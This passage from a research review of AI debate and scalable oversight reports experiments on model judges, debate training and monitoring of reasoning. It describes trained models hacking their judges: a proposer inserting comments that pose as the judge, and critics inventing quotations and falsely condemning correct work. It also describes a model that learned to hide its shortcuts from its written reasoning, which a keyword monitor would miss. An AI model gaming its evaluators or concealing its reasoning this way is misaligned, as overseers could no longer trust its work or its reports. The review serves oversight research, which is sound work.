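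### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues also had eight models judge the debates. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the stronger models started with little room to improve. In a second version, the researchers gave each judge a true or false general belief in its instructions, which brought most of the judges close to 50%.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after | Assigned beliefs, before → after |
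|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 44.2% → 39.8% |

Only five of the sixteen changes were statistically significant. Accuracy rose for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. It fell for Gemma without an assigned belief and for Qwen with one.

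Speaker order caused much of the small models' error. With no assigned belief, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 27.3% when it spoke second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. This is a defect of these judges more than of debate, and an overseer can detect it by showing the judge each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did with their model judges.

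The results from model judges with assigned beliefs are hard to compare with those from human judges. The models were instructed to answer from their assigned perspective and not to rely on general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been failing to respond to good arguments or following instructions.

### When model judges deliberate

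In the deliberation experiments, every judge had an assigned belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority was right 49.0% of the time after the debate. When the copies then had to discuss the case and agree on one answer, accuracy fell to 44.0%. It fell most, from 92.6% to 81.9%, in panels where two of the three copies had started with the true belief.

Part of this loss comes from the scoring. Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for most of the five-point drop. An overseer who passed those cases to a person would lose less.

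Without a requirement to agree, deliberation among seven copies of Claude slightly lowered individual accuracy, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. This is good evidence that mixed panels deliberate better than identical ones, but the whole procedure, including reading the debate, improved the mixed judges' accuracy by only three points, from 61.3%.

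The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The mixed judges differed in both their underlying models and the demographic personas the researchers assigned them. Nobody tested a simple vote among mixed judges, which might have done as well. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any of the methods.

### The judges who were outnumbered

The judges who found themselves in the minority after the debate show how deliberation went wrong. In panels of three Claude copies, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges gave way. This is conformity, and it did not favour the truth:

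| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with the false belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among the copies, outnumbered judges who were right had reported slightly more confidence than those who were wrong, but they gave in more often. Carro and colleagues suggest this could challenge the premise of debate that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

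The evidence for that is weak. The gap among identical copies was not statistically significant after correction. It also reversed in the mixed panels, and for panels of seven the effect of mixing was clear. No participant in these discussions was trying to deceive the others or had a reason to expose a falsehood. A judge with a false belief had been told in its instructions that it held that belief, and may have defended it more firmly as a result. The experiment tests whether a correct minority can persuade a majority of near-identical judges, and the minority usually failed.

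The results with human judges come closer to testing whether debate favors the truth, because one debater had to defend a falsehood and the other had a reason to attack it. After a debate, 58 people moved from wrong to right and 25 moved from right to wrong. Debate corrected more people than it misled, but not by enough for an overseer to trust a single verdict.

### Easier than real oversight

Human judges reached 88% accuracy in Khan's experiment and about 59% in Carro's, even though Carro's debaters were much stronger models. The most notable of many differences between the tasks is that Khan's judges had a tool that confirmed each quotation, while Carro's participants couldn't look anything up and had to trust the debaters' facts. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

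The texts were also short. Khan's debates were at most 900 words long, whereas someone overseeing the coffee report would have to follow an argument through 900 lines of code. Michael's debaters showed the judge only 3.5% of each story on average, which suggests that debate could work with much longer sources, but these experiments didn't test any.

Most of the judges were paid members of the public, and the researchers chose questions outside the judges' knowledge. This makes them a fair substitute for people supervising systems that know more than they do. Specialists might catch more false claims, but they might also hold stronger opinions. In Carro's experiment, no specialist had checked the statements that counted as true.

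The biggest gap is that no team trained its debaters to win, which was also true of the tests with model judges. Companies had also trained the models to be helpful and honest. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive consultants, those arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones, and the model judge became less accurate. More persuasive debaters had the opposite effect. But picking the best of 16 attempts is mild pressure compared with training, which could teach debaters tricks that no human judge has yet faced.

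## Experiments that train models by debate

Training a model by debate shifts it towards whatever the judge accepts, whereas prompting it to debate leaves it unchanged. Training therefore makes the model more accurate if correct answers are the most reliable way to win approval, but teaches it to sound confident if a confident tone works better.

Training also changes the main measure of success to whether the proposer's first answers improve, since developers keep only those answers. Kenton and colleagues, who trained a Gemini model this way in 2026, want the critic to argue like a highly motivated lawyer, whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer becomes more accurate.

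A judge can reject most correct answers and still train a model well. Suppose it accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favours correct answers. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers could do harm if it also accepts 95% of wrong answers written in a certain style, because training could then favour those wrong answers.

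*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows how badly training can go without a critic. The researchers trained a small model on school mathematics, rewarding it for the approval of a judge that couldn't see the correct answers. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. When they rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's approval rate barely changed.

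### Learning to argue about hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear gain from training debaters. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about short stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had tuned on human verdicts, and it saw only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and training favoured the one that made the judge more confident in the model's side.

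The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones. Training consultants, which argue alone, to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned the quirks of one judge.

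Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Across the training checkpoints, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for a reply, as after two-turn debates. An opponent may still have helped during training, because an unsupported claim looks worse beside a well-supported one.

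The debaters argued for assigned answers, so this experiment could teach them to argue better but not to choose correct answers more often. It also used stories hidden from the judge, the setting where debate had already done well without training.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive. In 2026, Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper stand-in that leaves the model unchanged. They sampled many solutions to each problem and favoured the ones that the judge scored highest, as training would. If a selector draws $n$ times from a pool of $N$ solutions and keeps the best, the chance that it ends up with the solution of rank $r$ (where $N$ is the judge's favourite) is

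$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when $n = 1$, 18% when $n = 10$ and 33% when $n = 20$. Raising $n$ therefore imitates stronger training. The same method can favour the critiques that most damage a solution.

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B, which gave one-word verdicts. The 28 problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Each problem took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost roughly $500.

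On programming, selecting for the judge's approval alone made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal from the proposer helped further on programming and puzzles but made results worse on formal proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate improved results more than giving the proposer extra thinking tokens did, but on proofs the extra tokens worked better.

Selecting the most damaging critiques worked no measurably better than using ordinary ones. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while favouring the harshest ones added little in most settings. These results fit poorly with the theory, which relies on an opponent who tries as hard as possible to win. But selecting from 50 attempts is a weak form of optimisation, and the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

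One of the published critiques also shows that such selection can reward wrong arithmetic when it leads the judge to the right verdict. The problem is to find how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. For the simplest network with two branches, the proposer's formula gives 6. The correct answer is 5, since the first move reaches one tip and getting from there to the other takes four moves on average. A weak critique also calculated 6, so it reported no conflict, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The stronger critique won, and its reward would have been the same had its arithmetic been right.

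### Training a Gemini model against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported full training runs with a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

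One model played both proposer and critic under different prompts. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the votes determined how the two roles split the reward, as described earlier. In both roles, the model could reason privately before it wrote. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
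|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The 45% recovery reported earlier is calculated from these peaks, where debate gained 2.11 of the 4.67 points that true answers added. Taken at face value, the published intervals give a range of roughly 17% to 74%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the intervals treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent and the true-answer peak comes from a single run. The four debate runs also differed in their word limits or prompts. There is stronger evidence that debate reached a higher peak at all.

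Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less informative. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The difference matters because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't know when to stop training.

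To keep training stable, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, so each step changed the model less. Only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. This slower training could by itself delay judge hacking, and the three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how a slower baseline would have behaved. A delay is less likely to be the whole explanation because the debate runs continued long after accuracy had levelled off. Training a baseline at the lower rate would test this directly.

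### What the two players learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The proposer trained by debate didn't pick up this habit, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, with little success. It was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end the reward had overridden this instruction and it rarely conceded.

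The researchers capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. In the early trials without a cap, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this partly to the order of play, since the critic can tailor its attack to a finished solution while the proposer has to anticipate every possible attack. They now expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

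A 150-word cap may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. The right cap may also be hard to find for tasks without ground-truth answers, although a critic that wins nearly every debate is still a visible warning sign.

The critic's knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main limitation. In a separate test, the researchers held the solutions fixed and used true answers to train the critic, which learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the true verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

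Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than in the baseline, and making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered the proposer's peak accuracy.

### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

Kenton and colleagues tested debate with a less capable judge by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. A proposer trained without a critic quickly learned to hack this judge. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as in debates before the stronger judge, which had not benefited from a rebuttal.

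The exchanges were poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttal. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, and the proposer's first solutions improved.

The researchers also prompted the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then removed the behaviour, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This also happened without a critic, so it is evidence about the strength of rewards in general more than about debate. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that a prompt is much easier to override than an aim that a model has acquired through training.

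Their results also suggest why judge hacking spreads so easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model hacked the judge sooner. Skill at pleasing the judge also carried over to new problems better than skill learned from true answers did. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

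### A critic that talked the judge out of correct answers

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment in which debate training made the judge less reliable. In that experiment, copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, debated problems from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

The proposer's accuracy rose to a level between that of a model trained with the judge alone and that of a model trained on true answers. But after about 50 training steps in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

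Accuracy can rise despite these bad verdicts as long as correct solutions still receive more reward than wrong ones. But an overseer using the same debates to check finished work would have had a worse critic and a worse judge than before training. The main curves come from one run of each design, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

### Training under the prover-estimator rules

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models under the rules of prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator gives probabilities for the prover's sub-claims and doesn't have to locate an error. Both players started as copies of the same Llama model, which had 1 billion parameters in the main runs and 3 or 8 billion in others. They debated questions about long stories, and a stronger commercial model stood in for the human judge.

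Contrary to what theory predicts, the estimator's probabilities did not become more accurate, and the prover did not learn to find the estimator's remaining errors. The estimator was right about 60% of the time throughout, with no clear trend, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a published transcript, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put nearly every probability close to 50%.

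Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch between what the rules reward and what a model can learn through gradual training. Their measurements also support the simpler explanation that the prover was hardly trained. It was scheduled for an update only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in a run of 100, and its behaviour stayed almost identical to that of the starting model, so the runs can't show what behaviour the incentives would eventually produce. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations, so longer training wasn't feasible on their hardware.

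The set-up also differed from the protocol because the estimator learned from the stand-in judge's labels for individual sub-claims, whereas in the theory a human judgment enters only at the end. Those labels were noisy, and the prover got no direct reward for splitting a claim sensibly. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator on well-formed sub-claims before having it compete with the prover. Their result shows that the protocol is hard to get working with small models, but it does not test the theorem.

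### What sets the pace of judge hacking

A weak judge may lead to hacking because it is weak relative to the model it trains, or because it is a poor judge whatever the model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (October 2026) compared these explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 models, without critics, against various frozen judges. All 12 pairings used school mathematics problems.

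Wang measured how much of a judge's remaining resistance training wore away. If $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at the start and $f$ is the share it accepts later, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}.$$

For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and about 86% late in training, so $h$ is about 0.81. The table gives the values late in training for all the judges paired with the smaller model.

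| Judge family | 1–1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7–8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| Llama 3 | – | 83% | 67% |
| OLMo-2 | 99% | – | 85% |

Larger judges were harder to fool than smaller ones in the same family, but the family mattered about as much as the size. The better a judge could separate correct answers from wrong ones before training, the less the model fooled it (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Testing a judge on labelled answers before training could therefore help an overseer estimate how easily the model will fool it.

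Wang planned in advance to compare two judges with different leads over their models. If the gap between judge and model determined how soon the model fooled the judge, the judge with the larger lead should have lasted at least as long as the other. Instead, its model fooled it 3.5 times sooner. This counts against the gap as the main cause, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it solved about as many problems as the model did, so the study provides little evidence about judges weaker than their models, the case that Kenton's team cares about most.

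The fooled judges mostly accepted ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. For instance, the largest Qwen judge approved a solution whose only error was in the last step of adding 5, 8 and 28, which gave 31 instead of 41. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points. The larger model gained 5.4 points when true answers were used as the reward, so the judge was at least part of the problem for that model. The smaller model made no clear gain even with true answers.

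### Rewarding critics for being right

A critic rewarded for winning has a reason to invent flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, avoided this by rewarding the critic for accuracy. Their team at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, where there is often no final answer to check. The method has four parts:

1. Mathematicians score a set of proofs as 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors) or 1 (complete).
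2. A critic model lists the flaws in each proof and predicts the score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts'.
3. A further model, trained on experts' ratings of critiques, checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. The critic's reward is multiplied by this rating.
4. The proof writer earns the critic's score, plus a smaller reward for assessing its own proof honestly.

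Without the third part, a critic could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an imaginary reason. Adding this check raised the average quality rating of critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. But the same checking model supplied both the reward and the rating, so some of this rise could itself be reward hacking.

The critic has to improve as the proof writer does. For each new proof, the system collected many critiques and had the checking model review the reported flaws. If the review confirmed enough of the critiques with the lowest score, the proof got that score as its label. If the review confirmed no flaws, the proof was labelled correct. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

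The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded those proofs, so the model hadn't merely learned to write proofs that its own critic would accept. But it used a great deal of computation at test time, starting from 64 candidate proofs per problem with 64 critiques of each. Shao and colleagues also didn't train a version against a frozen critic, so their results can't show how much updating the critic contributed.

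The critic in their method gains nothing when a proof fails, so there is no contest. The method also depends on experts who can grade the early proofs, and an overseer has no such experts for work that people can't check. *RLAC* (2025) keeps the contest but limits invented objections differently. Its critic names a specific requirement that an answer probably violates, and an external validator checks whether it does, so the method works where such a validator exists.

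### Where the results conflict

The results conflict most clearly on the judge, whose verdicts stayed informative in Kenton's main debate runs but deteriorated in the concurrent experiment on MATH. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen debaters could solve most of the MATH problems at the start. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report, so false objections are its main way to win. Kenton's runs also limited critiques to 150 words, while the other experiment allowed up to 768 tokens per message, including private reasoning. Kenton's early trials without a cap went wrong in a similar way, which suggests that the two teams saw the same tendency under different limits.

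The results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic did as well as an optimised one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debating against a frozen critic was no better than having no critic. A difference in how strongly the proposer was optimised could explain this. A proposer that only picks among 50 attempts has little chance to discover what a particular critic overlooks, while one that trains against a frozen critic for many steps can learn this, just as it learns what the judge overlooks. Nobody has yet run both methods with the same models and problems.

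Extra rounds have no consistent effect either. A rebuttal helped Kenton's weakened judge but not the standard one, and it helped Arcadia's debaters on two kinds of problem but hurt them on the third. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that longer debates slowed the removal of deliberate underperformance, and the same may be true of some other faults. More rounds give a weak judge more help, but they also give the debaters more chances to mislead it, and they make it harder to determine during training which message earned the reward.

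Even the baseline's results differ between experiments. Kenton's proposer became more accurate before it started to hack the judge, whereas accuracy hardly rose in Wang's experiment or in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Wang's models were far smaller, and the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning. If a model can't easily learn to solve more problems, persuading the judge may be the only way left to increase its reward.

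All these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed the answers to detect hacking. Kenton and colleagues consider the most important open question to be whether the benefits extend to tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research. They expect a judge to have more trouble recognising a plausible but wrong argument in those tasks than in mathematics. For such tasks, they propose training with smaller models and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers. The stronger judge could also make mistakes, and some might be the same as the training judge's.

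## What a written exchange reveals about how a decision was made

When nobody knows the right answer, an overseer may have little to go on except what the models wrote. Suppose three reviewers discuss the coffee report and reject it. The transcript might give a reason for the rejection that the overseer can check, such as the number of the faulty line. It might also accurately explain why each reviewer voted as it did, though a reviewer that cites the bad line may really have followed the other two. And it might show whose message changed the outcome, which the overseer needs to know to fix or replace the right model. A transcript can provide one of these without the others. For example, a critique can be easy to check even if its author had another reason for writing it.

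### Reasons that a weaker reader can check

*Legibility training* rewards a model for writing solutions that a weaker checker can verify. It usually takes the form of a *prover-verifier game*, in which a strong model, the prover, writes solutions and a weaker one, the verifier, estimates the probability that each is correct. Sometimes the prover plays a "sneaky" role and argues for a wrong answer, so the verifier has to learn to spot persuasive errors.

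Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models this way on school mathematics in 2024. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that the training also made solutions easier for people with limited time to check. This matters for oversight because people benefited even though the training pressure came from a small model.

The gain came with lower accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that Kirchner's model reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner's team called this loss the *legibility tax*.

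Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution for the verifier. They prove that at the equilibrium of their game, the translator always keeps the solver's final answer, and the verifier accepts every translation with a correct answer and rejects any text with a wrong one, however it is written.

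In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translations on 56.9%. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable managed only 22.3%. They suggest that the gap may be partly due to the single model having to write its proof without reasoning first. Current models usually reason first, so they might lose less accuracy. The translations became shorter and more structured with training, but no people tested whether they were easier to check.

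The method needs known answers during training because the verifier learns from solutions labelled right or wrong. A translation counts as "faithful" in the narrow sense that it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, even if the steps are entirely different. If the solver guessed, the translator could supply a tidy derivation that the solver never used. That derivation, if valid, would still let an overseer confirm the answer, but it would show very little about whether the solver can be trusted on the next problem.

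### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

Most of the debaters in these experiments could reason privately before they wrote a message, so their messages are advocacy, made up of reasons chosen to persuade the judge. Kenton's trained critic marked nearly every solution wrong, so an overseer couldn't tell from a critique whether the critic had found a real error.

The private reasoning is a better place to look, but it isn't a complete record either. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer.

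Training can make this worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Over the course of training:

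- words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number missing from the model's written reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Nearly two thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in its reasoning, so the reasoning remained useful to a close reader. But a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

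In a comparable run, Google removed the reasoning from view, and talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause. Dragan and Popa cite the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The lesson applies even more directly to debate messages, since training rewards or punishes debaters for how their messages affect the judge. A debater will probably learn to omit whatever loses votes. Debate has a safeguard that Google's run lacked, because an opponent gains by pointing out what is missing. But the opponent sees only the finished work, so while it can expose a skipped step in a solution, it can't show that the proposer skipped the step on purpose.

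The comparison run is mildly encouraging about private reasoning. Debates in which the judge reads only the messages resemble that run, so the debaters' private reasoning might stay fairly candid. But this is one small experiment, and it didn't involve debate. The same model also writes both the reasoning and the messages, so habits it learns in one could spread to the other over longer training.

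Models may also be able to choose what their reasoning shows. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning when asked, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. The absence of a penalty therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's reasoning is candid.

### When a model changes its mind

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the reasons a model writes come before or after its decision. They gave 2,400 questions to groups of three copies of a small model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in turn. A third of the questions concerned knowledge and reasoning, a third moral and political choices, and a third safety, such as whether to refuse a harmful request.

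Each copy first answered alone, and a majority vote on these answers was one baseline. The copies then spent three more rounds either on discussion or on *reflection*, in which each copy revised its answer without seeing the others', as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's comparison.

To find out when a copy had switched answers, the researchers took responses containing a switch, deleted everything the copy had written in that turn, and made it choose immediately. If this forced choice matched the new answer, the copy had in effect switched before it wrote any reasons.

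| Model | Switches already settled before writing, discussion | Same, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma | 48.5% | 12.6% |

For roughly half to two thirds of the switches in a discussion, the explanation in the transcript came after the choice it was meant to explain. Batra and colleagues checked that forcing an early answer didn't by itself produce this result. Copies that kept their answer gave that same answer 97% to 99% of the time when interrupted, and inserting neutral filler text made little difference. For Qwen, inserting the model's reasoning about a different question nearly eliminated the gap between the conditions, but this control is harder to interpret because most of the change came from the reflection figure, which rose to 48.0%.

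An early decision can still be a good one. A copy might recognise a correct proof at once and then write out a justification. But the overseer can't assume that the justification describes how the copy was persuaded.

Written answers can also fail to show that a model's position has changed. On moral and political questions, Qwen's forced choices changed 15 to 20 percentage points more often than its written answers. Some copies of the model were apparently leaning towards the others' positions even though their answers in the transcript stayed the same.

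### Tracing influence by editing the messages

The copies' own remarks are a poor guide to who influenced them. In discussions of twelve rounds, Qwen referred to the other copies in only about a fifth of its responses. Batra and colleagues therefore measured influence by changing what a copy read and seeing how its preferences moved. If a copy's earlier answer was $X$ and another copy had answered $Y$, the measure is

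$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X),$$

where $p$ is the probability the copy gives to each answer. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of $Y$ against $X$ by about 2.7.

Showing Qwen only the other copies' answers raised $m$ by 0.59, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. Showing it their reasoning with the final answers removed raised $m$ by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. This result favors discussion more than the timing result does, since the copies responded more to arguments than to answers alone. It is also hard to reconcile with the assumption behind Choi and colleagues' unchanged-belief theorem that only the number of answers matters. But this test doesn't distinguish correct arguments from ones that are merely persuasive.

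The stated source of a message also mattered. When the researchers swapped the labels so that another copy's text appeared as the reader's own earlier response, the odds shifted towards that text by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. Whether a copy was described as having a strong or poor track record mattered more than whether it was called a professor or an ordinary member of the public. A copy described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description. Because role descriptions in the prompt affect the outcome, an overseer needs to keep them with the transcript.

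The team also blocked the models' *attention* to the other copies' messages. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Blocking it removed all of the messages' influence in Llama and Gemma but only about 80% in Qwen, which has a second way of carrying information forward. A monitoring tool that traced only attention would miss about a fifth of the influence in a model like Qwen.

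### More agreement on wrong answers

Discussion made the groups slightly more accurate than a vote on their first answers. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2% for Qwen and by 1.2 points for Gemma. Llama's rise, from 77.3% to 77.8%, could be due to chance. These figures cover only questions on which every copy gave a readable answer. Including the other questions would make discussion look about three points better than the vote, but only because unreadable first answers count against the vote.

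Unanimous wrong answers increased by more. All three Qwen copies gave the same wrong answer on 6.6% of questions with reflection and 9.8% with discussion. For Llama, the figure rose from 11.8% to 19.2%, and for Gemma it rose by 3.6 points. What counts as wrong is debatable for some of the moral questions, whose answer labels nobody checked independently. But the rate also rose on knowledge questions, from 11.0% to 22.9% for Llama.

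After discussion, the Qwen groups were wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so about 91% of their errors were unanimous. For Llama, the figure was 86%. An overseer who reviewed only the split decisions would miss nearly all the mistakes.

Longer discussions left even less disagreement to review. On questions where the first answers had differed, 94% to 99% of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with about 36% when the copies reflected alone. By the formula for effective votes, three copies that had discussed counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while three that had reflected alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

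When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended up unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. The first answers explain much of the outcome, and an overseer who kept only the final round would lose them. The groups were again identical copies of small models, so the effects may differ in size for larger models or mixed groups.

### Asking the agents who was at fault

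When agents do different jobs, an overseer may want to know which one caused a failure, but the fault may not lie with any single agent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 taxonomy by Mert Cemri and colleagues, traces a large share of failures to the system's design and to agents working at cross purposes, not to the underlying model alone. For instance, if the design sends a warning to the wrong agent, every message in the transcript can still look reasonable.

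Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tested whether the agents themselves can find the fault. Their full procedure has five steps:

1. A separate model lists every component that could have failed, including agents, software, equipment and people.
2. Each agent reviews the session alone and reports any problems in its own work or that of others.
3. The agents read one another's reports and question one another.
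4. Each agent votes privately for the component or components it blames.
5. The votes are combined into one verdict.

The researchers compared this with a single model that read the whole record, and with versions of the procedure that had parts removed. In one test, twelve agents ran a simulated investment firm in which the researchers had planted one fault, such as a news analyst inventing a corporate scandal. The table shows how often each method identified the faulty component.

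| Model | Single evaluator | Vote after private review | Vote after reading all reviews | Vote after questioning as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
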